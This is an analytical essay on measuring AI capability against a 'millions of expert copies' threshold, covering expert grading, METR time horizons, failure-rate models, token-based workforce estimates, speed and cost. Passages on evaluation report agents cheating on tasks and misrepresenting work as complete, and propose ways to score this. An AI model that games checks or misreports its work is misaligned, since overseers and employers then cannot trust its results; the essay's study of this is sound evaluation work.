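The team then spent more than a hundred hours reading the agents' logs. The agents had proposed some directions that impressed the experts, but soon dropped them because of low-quality or made-up data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. Their own AI-generated reviews contained many of the objections the experts later made, and the agents responded by adding caveats to their existing findings. Both runs stopped with hours left and more than half of the budget for model use unspent.

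That last detail makes a shortage of resources an unlikely explanation. The agents could carry out research but were bad at deciding which research was worth doing. More copies with the same judgement might well abandon the same good ideas. Still, two papers are a small sample. The experts also knew that an AI had written what they were reading, and the essay concedes that they may have preferred their own approach to the question.

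Other results are more favourable to AI. Lu and colleagues, in *Nature* (March 2026), described an automated pipeline that came up with research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review for a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference. Chan and colleagues call this an early proof of concept. Workshops usually have a lower bar for acceptance than the conferences that host them. The pipeline also had an easier task than the agents in the shadow evaluation, because it could choose a topic that suited it.

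Chan and colleagues also report that AI systems working autonomously have produced better solutions than human experts to a problem in AI safety research. Their example is Anthropic's work on automated alignment researchers (August 2026). Alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. This result is stronger evidence of expert ability than a workshop paper, because the systems beat specialists at a problem in their own field.

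These results are compatible with the failed papers. Researchers need a measure to say that one solution is better than another, and a system can use the same measure to tell whether it is making progress. The agents in the shadow evaluation had no such measure, so they had to judge for themselves whether a direction was promising, and they judged badly. How much an AI workforce could do for a field may therefore depend on how much of the field's research can be scored reliably.

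### Where graders disagree

Human graders agree with one another more often than they agree with automated graders. On GDPval the gap was about five percentage points, and on the freelance projects the AI judge passed more than twice as many as people did. Whenever a company reports a score for professional work, the first thing to check is whether people graded it.

Agreement among human evaluators can also look better than it is. Scale AI reports 94.4% agreement on the freelance projects, with three evaluators voting on each. But high agreement is easy to reach when nearly every project fails. Two evaluators who each passed 2.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time. The 94.4% is therefore weak evidence that evaluators would agree about borderline work, which will become much more common as the models improve.

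Disagreement is widest in research because "good enough" has no fixed meaning there. Workshop reviewers decide whether a paper is worth presenting. The experts in the shadow evaluation judged whether a paper answered a question they cared about, and they had their own answer to compare it with.

None of this casts much doubt on the conclusion about competence. Current systems produce professional-quality work on many tasks when someone gives them clear instructions and the necessary materials. On whole projects they fail more often than they succeed, even if one accepts the 41.3% at face value. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* covers the July 2026 results of Agents' Last Exam, which were similar, with agents completing about one assignment in four. All these results fall well short of a threshold that requires expert-level work on 80% of whole projects, though the freelance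 scores have changed so fast that any such statement should be dated.

### Measuring breadth

Skill is uneven even between closely related fields. When GPT-6 Astra appeared, it set a record on the mathematics version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. On the software-engineering version, it scored 164, below Fable 5.1's 167 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*).

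Agents' success rates also vary widely within AI research. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives OpenAI's own estimates for late 2026. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing software to run and serve finished models. They succeeded at 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analysis tasks and 43% of research infrastructure tasks.

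Testers also can't predict models' weak spots from how long a task takes people. On the Remote Labor Index, success does not fall as human working time rises, so time horizons are a poor summary of broad ability. For example, models still can't transcribe music, which a skilled professional can do quickly, but they can make some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours.

A test of breadth should therefore start from a list of occupations and the tasks that fill their working hours, and draw tasks from that list at random. Choosing tasks because experts find them interesting or because they are easy to grade brings back the selection problem. If *s*ᵢ is the success rate on task type *i* and *h*ᵢ is the number of hours people spend on it, the average weighted by hours is Σ*h*ᵢ*s*ᵢ / Σ*h*ᵢ. This estimates the share of current working time that falls on tasks the system can do. The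 results should also include the success rates on the weakest task types, because a system with a good average can still hardly ever finish a whole project.

Suppose every project in some field needs eight types of task, which take equal time. An AI worker succeeds at seven of them 90% of the time and at the eighth 10% of the time. Its average success rate is (7 × 90% + 10%)/8 = 80%. If failures are independent and one failure ruins the project, it completes about 5% of projects (0.9⁷ × 0.1). A worker that succeeded at all eight types 80% of the time would have the same average and complete about 17%.

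Improving the strong skills barely helps. If the worker became perfect at the other seven types, its average would rise to 89%, but it would still complete only 10% of projects. If instead a person took over the eighth type and never failed at it, the person and the original worker would together complete 48%. A single missing skill can limit a whole research process in the same way.

Weighting by hours can make this harder to see. If the eighth type took only 2% of the time, the weighted average would be 88%, even though the AI would still complete only 5% of projects. The weighted average is the right measure for estimating how much labour AI might save, but judging whether AI can replace a human worker requires the success rate on complete projects.

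Identifying a system's weakest fields requires many tasks in each field. OpenAI has released 220 GDPval tasks to the public, an average of five for each of the 44 occupations. If a system succeeds at four out of five, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 99%. Even a system with a true rate of 80% in every occupation would by chance score 40% or less in two or three of the 44, and an evaluator could wrongly report those as weak fields. Measuring a rate of 80% to within ten points takes about 60 tasks per field, and the fields with the lowest scores should be tested again with new tasks.

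Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, argue that it is a mistake to choose a benchmark's fields by their share of economic output, because they expect AI's effects to concentrate in a few fields where the best models are worth their price. Their benchmark has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, biology, law and AI self-improvement, and leaves out government and real estate. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering.

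Their choice of fields suits the compression claim better, since a system could speed up biology without being able to sell a house. It doesn't suit Amodei's definition, which requires ability beyond a Nobel Prize winner's in most relevant fields, or a claim about remote work in general. With either choice of fields, the published results show that systems' abilities are uneven. The same system can match a good professional in one part of a job and be unable to do the next, so an employer who wants the whole job done still needs a person for the rest.

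## Testing unsupervised work on long tasks

A system that can do every part of a job may still be unable to finish the job alone, because a long task gives it more chances to make mistakes and build on them. The best-known measure of the ability to complete long tasks alone is METR's time horizon, which measures a task's length by the time a skilled person would need. The AI usually runs for less time than that, because agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

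### How METR measures a time horizon

METR introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) and explains the current version on a web page that tracks the results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR first pays people to do the tasks. They work in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity and have about five years' experience on average. METR gives them generally the same instructions and tools as the AI and asks them to work quickly. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken by the people who succeeded, so a task that took one person an hour and another four hours counts as a two-hour task.

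An agent then makes six attempts at each task, within a limit on time and tokens. Software scores the attempts, and people review any in which the agent may have cheated.

METR next fits a curve to the results. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, this is a logistic curve that predicts success from the logarithm of human time. One way to write it is

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the human time, and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is 50%, so *h* is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is the length at which the same curve passes through 80%.

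A task has to be a single piece of work that is hard to split up. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems are still one-hour tasks, but debugging a complex system can be a long task, because each repair exposes a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

A 50% success rate can also average over tasks that a model always completes and tasks that it always fails. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest, so running it again would have helped only with the rest.

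### Latest values and doubling times

In January 2026 METR (2026) re-estimated its horizons with a larger set of 228 tasks. The 50% horizon was 3.5 minutes for the March 2023 version of GPT-4, 3 hours 34 minutes for GPT-5 and 5 hours 20 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. These values are approximate because METR corrected a statistical mistake in its method in March 2026. METR then estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6.

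In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, gives its 50% horizon as 16 hours. METR calls its measurements above 16 hours unreliable, so the true value could be much higher. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts the same model's 80% horizon at about four hours.

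METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new plot includes more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models were weaker at tasks that required judgement. For example, METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. This update is a better source for a current horizon than an extrapolation of the old suite. One such extrapolation, which Naam attributes to Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours, puts the best available models at 30 to 40 hours, but its task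 lengths were derived from an Anthropic capability index, not measured directly.

Estimates of how fast the horizon doubles depend mainly on the starting date:

| Period | Source | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | METR, January 2026 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | METR, January 2026 | 131 days | 7-fold |
| Since 2024 | METR, January 2026 | 89 days | 17-fold |
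| Not stated | Newsroom America, November 2026 | 4 months | 8-fold |

The measured doubling time also depends on the choice of tasks. With the older set of 170 tasks, METR's doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. Changing the tasks shortened it to 131 days because old models did worse on the new set and recent ones did better. The estimated horizon rose by 55% for GPT-5 and fell by 57% for one version of GPT-4. A forecast that assumes a doubling every three months therefore relies on a short series of measurements and on one selection of tasks.

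### What a 16-hour horizon implies for a week of work

Employers usually need a success rate much higher than 50%, and Marcus objects that a graph with such a low threshold does not address reliability at all. The horizon at a higher success rate depends on how failures are spread over a task.

The simplest assumption is a constant failure rate, under which an agent that is still on track has the same chance of going wrong in the next hour however long it has been working. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested in 2025 that METR's data fitted this pattern. Success then falls like the amount of a radioactive substance:

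*p* = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

A model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours succeeds on 50% of 16-hour tasks, 25% of 32-hour tasks and 12.5% of 48-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is 16 × log₂(1/0.8), or about 5.2 hours, and the same formula gives a 99% horizon of only 14 minutes.

Gus Hamilton reanalysed the data with a more flexible formula, the Weibull survival curve:

*p* = 2^(−(*t*/*h*)^κ)

When κ is 1, this is Ord's formula. When κ is below 1, an agent's hourly failure rate falls the longer it works without failing. Hamilton estimated κ at roughly 0.6 to 0.9 for the best models and 0.37 for people. The two formulas fit the existing data about equally well, but Ord has since said that Hamilton is probably right about the falling rate.

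The table compares the two with the type of curve METR uses. All three columns assume a 50% horizon of exactly 16 hours. The last column also uses Naam's figure of four hours for the 80% horizon, which makes *b* equal to 1.

| | Constant failure rate | Falling rate (κ = 0.7) | METR's type of curve (*b* = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon | 5.2 hours | 3.2 hours | 4 hours |
| 99% horizon | 14 minutes | 2 minutes | 10 minutes |
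| Success on a 40-hour week | 18% | 27% | 29% |
| Success on a 160-hour month | 0.1% | 3% | 9% |
| 50% horizon needed for 80% success on a week's work | 124 hours | 202 hours | 160 hours |

Two systems can have the same 50% horizon even if one's failure rate falls during a task and the other's stays constant. The system with the falling rate then finishes more month-long projects but makes more mistakes on five-minute jobs. It also needs a longer 50% horizon before it can do a week's work with 80% reliability.

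The dispute over which curve is right matters little for week-long tasks, because all three predict a success rate between about one in six and one in three. For month-long tasks, their predictions differ by a factor of nearly 100, and the old suite had far too few long tasks to show which is right.

Mythos Preview's 80% horizon is about four hours, shorter than the 5.2 hours that a constant failure rate would give. The gap is proportionally much larger for Claude Opus 4.5. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives its original horizons as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%, whereas a constant failure rate would put the 80% horizon at 93 minutes. Both results favour Hamilton, but only weakly, because Mythos Preview's 50% value is little more than a lower limit and both estimates are noisy.

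Even a clear departure from the constant failure rate wouldn't prove that agents become more reliable as they work. Suppose half of all tasks suit a model, and it has a 50% chance of failing within 100 hours on those tasks but within one hour on the rest. The failure rate is constant within each group, but the average success rate falls from 75% on one-hour tasks to 52% on four-hour tasks and then only to 47% on eight-hour tasks. The overall failure rate seems to fall because the model fails early on the unsuitable tasks. GPT-5 always succeeds at some tasks and always fails at others, which suggests that differences between tasks are a large part of the explanation.

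This distinction affects whether an AI workforce would benefit from repeating tasks. If failures were random, with an 18% chance of success per attempt, an organisation that ran the same week-long task five times would have a 63% chance of at least one success, though it would need to recognise the successful attempt to use it. If the model can't do the task, all five attempts will fail.

People seem to get steadier as they work on a project, probably because they learn more about it. Current agents mostly keep a record of what they have done and reread it, while the model itself stays the same. Hamilton saw no sign that larger models had a lower κ, but he had few models and wide margins of error, and he warned against drawing strong conclusions from the result.

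### Where the measurement breaks down

Of the 228 tasks in METR's January suite, only 31 took people eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of those and estimated the rest. Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR, says in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that this is why she doesn't take the 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 literally. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, quotes her colleague David Rein as calling the measurement "extremely noisy."

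The upper limit is so high because the model solved some of the hardest tasks. To measure a horizon well, an evaluator needs both tasks the model usually solves and tasks it usually fails.

High success rates are hard to measure for a different reason. To show with 95% confidence that a model succeeds at least 99% of the time, an evaluator needs to see it complete about 300 separate tasks without a failure. If even one task in a hundred is broken, a perfect model will probably fail this test. METR therefore doesn't report a 99% horizon.

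The human times are open to dispute even where METR measured them. Its contractors start each task without knowing the project, as a new hire or freelancer would, and METR thinks they probably take longer than an expert who already knows it. A "two-hour" task might take the project's regular engineer much less time. METR also introduces an opposite bias by averaging only successful attempts, because people who would have needed a very long time may have given up. Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, also objects that the people timed are an extremely small and biased sample of METR's peers. These problems are a good reason to doubt that a 12-hour horizon corresponds to 12 hours of ordinary professional work. They matter less for comparisons between models, which all attempt the same tasks.

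When an agent cheats, its measured success rate depends on how the evaluator scores the cheating. Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts at 16-hour tasks. It succeeds honestly in 50, gets the points by cheating in 20 and fails in 30. Its success rate is 50% if cheating counts as failure, 63% if the evaluator discards the cheating attempts and 70% if cheating counts as success. Assuming a constant failure rate per hour of task length, these rates imply 50% time horizons of 16, 24 and 31 hours. Evaluators judging the agent as a worker should count cheating as failure, because the employer doesn't get the work. To find out what the agent could have done honestly, they have to close the loophole and run the task again.

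METR's tasks are also cleaner than most work. Witkin lists several differences that METR acknowledges: software can score every task, no task involves working with other agents, few require using a limited resource sparingly, and few have severe consequences for a mistake. In a follow-up closer to real work, METR (2025) gave agents 18 issues from two large open-source software projects, which had taken the projects' maintainers 1.3 hours on average. It found that agents perform substantially worse when people judge the result as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

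### Evidence from real work

The largest body of evidence from outside the test suite comes from OpenAI's records of what its researchers ask agents to do. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that the agents' estimated success rate had risen between March and October from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on those of four to eight hours. On these figures, the 50% horizon for real research work at OpenAI was a little over two hours in October. By comparison, Mythos Preview had reached at least 16 hours on METR's suite five months earlier.

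The figures also bear on the dispute between Ord and Hamilton. If the failure rate were constant, doubling the length of a task would square the chance of success, so 46% would fall to 21%. OpenAI's agents succeeded 35% of the time, which corresponds to a κ of about 0.4, an even steeper decline in the failure rate than Hamilton found. However, researchers may hand over a long task only when they expect the agent to cope with it, which would produce the same pattern.

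OpenAI warned that part of the rise since March may also come from changes in what researchers delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). The direction of this bias is unclear, because researchers will choose more suitable tasks as they learn what agents do well, but will also try harder ones as they come to trust them.

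Naam combines OpenAI's data with similar data from Google and calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on real tasks that take about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faulty tools. He finds that estimates based on METR's suite are 33 times the OpenAI figure and 41 times the Google figure. He concludes that the famous charts badly mislead people about real work.

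Part of this gap comes from how tasks are timed. METR times people who are new to a project, and Naam says an expert in the field might be as much as ten times faster. That would still leave a three- or fourfold gap, which messier tasks could plausibly explain. Naam is right that METR's horizon shouldn't be read as the length of job a company can hand over. The suite may still be useful for tracking progress, since success on OpenAI's longer tasks nearly tripled in seven months.

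OpenAI's numbers also have weaknesses. In its September report, OpenAI estimated the human time for each task instead of measuring it, used an AI agent to classify the outcomes, and left out sessions with uncertain outcomes. AI judges passed far too many of the freelance projects in the previous section, so the AI classifier may well have counted too many sessions as successes. OpenAI also counted the assisted successes mentioned earlier, which made up more than half of all successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks. Unless the agents would have recovered without help, their unaided success rate on those tasks was less than half the reported rate.

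There is much less evidence about a full week of unsupervised research. The agents in the six-day shadow evaluation failed through poor judgement and gave up early. A time horizon measured on well-specified software tasks would not have predicted either problem.

### A protocol for the autonomy condition

To cover the range in Amodei's definition, a test could use tasks that take people 8, 40 and 160 hours and report the results for each length separately, because a good result on day-long tasks is weak evidence about tasks that take months. The human times should come from people who already know the field and the project, not from estimates made afterwards.

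The test needs about 60 tasks of each length. Succeeding on 54 of 60 is good evidence that a system's true success rate is above 80%, since a system with a rate of exactly 80% would do that well only about 3% of the time. Timing one person on 60 month-long tasks would take 9,600 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. It would be faster to use finished, unpublished projects for which people recorded their hours. Only the agent's first attempt should count, because choosing the best of several attempts is skilled work that somebody would have to do.

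The agent may ask questions, and a person who knows only what the original client knew may answer them in writing. Nobody may volunteer a correction, point out an error, suggest a new approach or restart a stalled run. If somebody does, the evaluator records the task as an assisted success, which doesn't count towards the 80%. The evaluator should also publish the number of questions and the minutes people spent answering them, because an agent that asks 40 questions a day still relies heavily on people.

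Results that look finished but are wrong are the most troublesome. Chan and colleagues say that current systems sometimes cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work. Infobae reports that some OpenAI researchers complained of low-quality output that needs close review before anyone uses it at a larger scale. An evaluator should therefore separate the failures an agent reported from those it presented as complete.

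Suppose two systems each succeed on 80 of 100 projects. The first reports that it couldn't finish 15 of the rest and delivers wrong work on the other five, while the second delivers wrong work on all 20. About 6% of the work the first system presents as complete is wrong, compared with 20% for the second, so the second needs far more checking. A reasonable limit on this error rate might be 5%, or the rate among human professionals on the same tasks if that is higher. To measure both rates, graders should inspect human and AI work together without knowing which is which, then inspect it again after someone has tried to build on it, because some errors only show up then.

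## Counting the copies, their speed and their cost

Suppose a system passed every test described so far. To meet Amodei's definition, its owner would still have to run millions of copies, each much faster than a person. We can estimate both numbers from hardware that AI companies already have, because every copy works by writing tokens and a given set of chips can write only so many a day. The estimate is a single division:

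worker-equivalents = tokens an organisation can generate per day ÷ tokens needed for one human working day of output

A worker-equivalent is enough output to replace one person's working day, every day. The number of copies can differ from the number of worker-equivalents, because one fast copy that runs around the clock may supply several and a slow one may supply less than one.

### Two published estimates

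Epoch AI applied this calculation to OpenAI in October 2025, in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* It estimated the supply of tokens in two ways, from OpenAI's chips and from usage. OpenAI was running its models on the equivalent of about 480,000 Nvidia H100 chips, enough for about 10²⁵ operations a day. GPT-5 probably needed 100 to 600 billion operations per token, so the chips could generate roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. For the usage estimate, ChatGPT probably sent about 4 billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens each, plus a quarter more for software developers' use of the model, that makes 20 trillion tokens a day. Epoch AI combined the two estimates into a median of 19 trillion.

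Epoch AI also used two methods to estimate the tokens in a working day. People think at around 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in eight hours. Dividing the supply of 19 trillion tokens by 240,000 gives 79 million worker-equivalents, but only if a GPT-5 token accomplishes as much as a token of human thought. On METR's software tasks, GPT-5 used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens to do what takes a person an hour. At that rate, an eight-hour day takes 800,000 to 8 million tokens, and the same supply gives 2.4 to 24 million worker-equivalents. Epoch AI's combined estimate has a median of 7 million and a 90% interval from 400,000 to 300 million.

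Chan and colleagues use the same method with rounder numbers. They assume that OpenAI can generate about ten trillion tokens a day and that a researcher's day of work corresponds to 500,000 tokens, the average that models wrote in runs of up to eight hours on RE-Bench. This gives 20 million copies. If a day of work takes ten times more or ten times fewer tokens, which they allow for, the range is 2 to 200 million.

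| Tokens per working day | Basis | Workers from 10 trillion tokens a day | Workers from 19 trillion tokens a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 240,000 | Human thinking pace | 42 million | 79 million |
| 500,000 | RE-Bench runs | 20 million | 38 million |
| 800,000 | METR tasks, low | 13 million | 24 million |
| 8 million | METR tasks, high | 1.3 million | 2.4 million |

The answer depends most on how many tokens a day's work takes. Moving down either column changes the answer 33-fold, while moving across a row less than doubles it. Even Epoch AI's full range for how many tokens the chips could generate, 10 to 100 trillion, spans only a factor of ten. Someone who wants a better estimate should therefore measure how many tokens current models use on real research tasks before finding out how many chips a company owns.

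Both task-based figures probably make the workforce look too large. The RE-Bench figure counts what models wrote during a run, whether or not they did as well as a researcher would have in the same time. The METR figure treats a working day as eight separate one-hour tasks, although one eight-hour task is much harder for agents than eight short ones. Other errors make the workforce look too small. For example, Epoch AI points out that GPT-5 can translate a text with far fewer tokens than a person would think while translating it.

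An older method compares chips with brains instead of counting tokens. If a human brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, 10²⁵ operations a day are enough to run about 100,000 of them. Running around the clock, they would do the work of perhaps 350,000 people working eight-hour days, which is a twentieth of Epoch AI's median. The brain figure is very uncertain. More importantly, we can't use it to work out how much work a GPT-5 token does. The token method at least starts from tasks that models have completed, so it is the better one for current AI.

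### What the number leaves out

The figures of 7 million and 20 million apply only to tasks the model can do, so they don't show how many jobs AI could fill. If the model never completes a task, there is no number of tokens per completed task to divide by. Current models can't transcribe music, for example, so seven million worker-equivalents of GPT-5 couldn't transcribe any. Epoch AI makes the same qualification and adds that people can do many tasks that AI can't do however much compute it uses.

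Chan and colleagues conclude from their number that one company's present compute could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, if expert-level AI costs about as much to run as today's models. It may well cost more. If each token cost ten times as much and a day's work took ten times as many tokens, a count of 20 million would fall to 200,000.

That would still be many times the thousands of researchers that the leading companies employ. AI workers would therefore outnumber human AI researchers even if the estimate were a hundred times too high, though there would not be the "millions" that Amodei describes.

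### Newer hardware and the memory limit

OpenAI has bought more chips since the first estimate. In that estimate, Epoch AI put OpenAI's total at 1.1 million H100-equivalents, including those used for training and experiments. Epoch AI later derived a total of about 1.7 million from the power capacity of OpenAI's data centres. If the same share of chips ran models and nothing else had changed, the median would rise from 7 million worker-equivalents to about 11 million.

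However, counting operations is a poor guide to how many agents a chip can serve. A model stores intermediate results for every token it has read, and an agent working on a long project may have read hundreds of thousands. The chip must keep these results in memory and fetch them again for each new token, so it can run out of memory while much of its arithmetic capacity is idle.

Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index tries to measure this. It assumes that an agent has already read 262,000 tokens and that each further request adds about 1,000. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that, by this measure, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The comparison covers the year to the second quarter of 2026, according to a Russian news report, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). On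 the index, one Nvidia GB300 chip can do as much of this work as eight older H200s.

These figures are modelled. When Epoch AI checked the predictions against a real AI model, Kimi K3, the GB300 delivered about half the predicted throughput. Epoch AI also expects growth to slow, since Nvidia's next platform should bring only a 2.2-fold gain per chip.

Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimated the number of agents from projected 2025–2027 shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the scarce component in AI chips. They calculated how many GB300-equivalents this memory could supply and multiplied by the number of agents each could run. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* summarises the result as 33 to 171 million agents running at once on the most capable models, or billions on efficient open ones. These are worldwide totals, and delays in building data centres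 could keep some of the chips out of use. A company with a tenth of the hardware could run about 3 to 17 million agents on the most capable models.

So a single large company could plausibly run "millions of copies" by the end of 2027, if it used nearly all its chips for agents and the model that met the threshold took no more compute to run than today's best.

### How fast each copy works

Spread over eight hours, the same 240,000 tokens equal a human pace of about 8 tokens a second, so a model that writes 100 tokens a second thinks about 12 times as fast as a human. Amodei's 10 to 100 times human speed would require roughly 83 to 833 tokens a second.

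Any claim that an AI "thinks" some number of times faster than people depends on the assumed speed of human thought, and other assumptions give very different answers. Aschenbrenner assumes 100 tokens a minute, which would make the same model 60 times as fast as a person. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* equates 500 words a second with 50 times human speed, which implies a human pace of 10 words a second and would make the model only about 8 times as fast.

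An employer cares about when the work will be finished, which depends on how much the model has to write. At 100 tokens a second, GPT-5 needs 17 minutes to do an hour of human work if the work takes 100,000 tokens. It needs 2 hours 47 minutes, longer than the person, if the work takes a million.

The table shows both measures at several speeds. The figures of 20 and 60 tokens a second are minimum targets for each agent's speed, which NVIDIA cites from a benchmark of agent hardware running the open model DeepSeek V4 Pro. A company can run its own copies faster if it pays for the hardware. The last column divides Epoch AI's 19 trillion tokens a day among copies that never stop writing.

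| Tokens per second | Multiple of human thinking pace | Time to do one hour of human work | Copies at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.4 | 1.4 to 14 hours | 11 million |
| 60 | 7 | 28 minutes to 4.6 hours | 3.7 million |
| 100 | 12 | 17 minutes to 2.8 hours | 2.2 million |
| 833 | 100 | 2 to 20 minutes | 260,000 |

METR found that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks the agents complete. This fits the short end of these ranges better than the long end, but it may also reflect which tasks the agents complete.

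All these times leave out waiting. If a person's eight-hour task includes two hours of waiting for tests to run, a copy that works 12 times as fast finishes the task only 3.2 times as fast, and one that works 100 times as fast finishes it only 3.9 times as fast.

Agents can lose their speed advantage entirely when they use ordinary desktop software. A blog post, 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), cites research in which agents needed 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps as people to complete the same tasks with mouse and menus. It concludes that agents are no faster than people at such work, and may be slower. This is weaker evidence than timing current agents directly, but it is a reason not to apply the 12-fold figure to all office work.

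Copies can work without stopping, so even one that works only as fast as a person gets through a 40-hour working week in less than two days.

### Faster copies or more copies

Every owner of an AI workforce has to choose between more copies and faster ones, as the last column of the table shows. With a fixed supply of tokens, making each copy ten times as fast leaves a tenth as many.

The actual trade-off between the speed and number of copies is worse than that. To write a token, the chips have to load the model's weights from memory, and one load can serve many copies at once. Epoch AI, in modeling Nvidia's systems, assumes that each step takes as long as the arithmetic or the data transfer from memory, whichever is slower. When few copies share a system, loading takes most of the time and the arithmetic units are mostly idle. Adding copies then raises total output, but as their number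 grows, each waits longer for its next token. Running copies very fast therefore leaves much of the hardware's capacity unused, so 260,000 is an optimistic count for copies at 100 times human thinking speed.

Benchmarks now measure this trade-off. Artificial Analysis replays the recorded work of real coding agents and counts how many agents a system can serve per megawatt of power while each still gets its tokens quickly enough. NVIDIA says its GB300 systems serve up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as its H200 systems, but it sells both, and the figure is for the most favourable case.

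Whether it is better to run many slow copies or a few fast ones depends on the work. Many slow copies are better for checking ten thousand unrelated files, but not for a proof in which each step depends on the one before, because most of them would have nothing to do. Research includes both kinds of work, so one of the corrections in a later calculation is for how well research divides among workers.

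AI 2027 forecasts one million copies running at 50 times human speed. By its own conversion to tokens, those copies would write about three times as many tokens a day as Epoch AI estimated for all of OpenAI in 2025, using only 6% of one company's compute. The forecast depends on specialised chips and large gains in model efficiency by the end of 2027, so it does not describe what existing hardware could do.

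### The cost of another copy

Copying a model's file costs almost nothing. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which a data-centre connection of 100 gigabits a second can move in about 80 seconds.

Running a copy costs far more than copying the file. OpenAI was spending about $13 billion a year on compute in mid-2025, and about 44% of its hardware was running models. If 44% of the money also went to running models, that cost about $5.7 billion a year, or roughly $800 for each of the 7 million worker-equivalents Epoch AI estimated. Across the 90% interval for the number of workers, the cost per worker ranges from $19 to $14,000 a year. Even $14,000 is a small fraction of an engineer's salary.

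The total is also large enough to limit how many copies a company runs. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure for training and running models in the third quarter of 2026. While chips are scarce, a company that uses some to run an AI worker also gives up their other uses, such as serving a paying customer or running an experiment.

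Epoch AI compares what a customer would pay for an hour of debugging. A software engineer would cost $50 to $100, and GPT-5 would cost $1 to $10 at $10 per million tokens. The AI is therefore 5 to 100 times cheaper if it succeeds and nobody has to check its work. The formula given earlier for the cost of each success, (*c* + *h*)/*p*, accounts for failures and checking. If the agent succeeds 80% of the time and an engineer paid $100 an hour spends six minutes checking each attempt, a success costs $14 to $25, so the AI is still at least four times cheaper than that engineer.

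The comparison is different for longer tasks. A six-hour task would cost $600 at the same wage. At GPT-5's prices, each attempt costs $6 to $60, and an hour of checking adds $100. At the 35% success rate that OpenAI reported for research tasks of this length, a success costs about $300 to $460. If successes that involved human help count as failures, the rate is at most about 17.5% and a success costs roughly $610 to $910, so the company would do better to give the task to the person.

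Checking makes up most of that cost. Even if the tokens were free, each success would still cost $570 at a 17.5% success rate. Cheaper models alone won't make agents much cheaper for work of this kind. The agents need to succeed more often or make mistakes that are easier to spot. The hour of checking is an assumption, and software that can test its own output needs much less checking.

### How quickly the price is falling

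Epoch AI's *The plunging price of thought* (September 2026), by Luke Emberson and David Roodman, finds that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. For each score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games, the researchers found the cheapest model that could reach it at each date. They counted the tokens each model used as well as the price per token, because a model with a lower price per token can still cost more if it uses more tokens. The fullest press account is a Portuguese article, Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*.

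One of their examples is a score of 75%, adjusted for guessing, on GPQA Diamond, a set of doctorate-level science questions. In early 2025, a model from OpenAI's o3 family reached this score at about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached it at $0.0004 a question.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, find that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls more slowly, by 5- to 10-fold a year, on tests that include software engineering. They also find that the cost of running the best models has risen 3- to 18-fold a year, because those models are larger and reason for longer.

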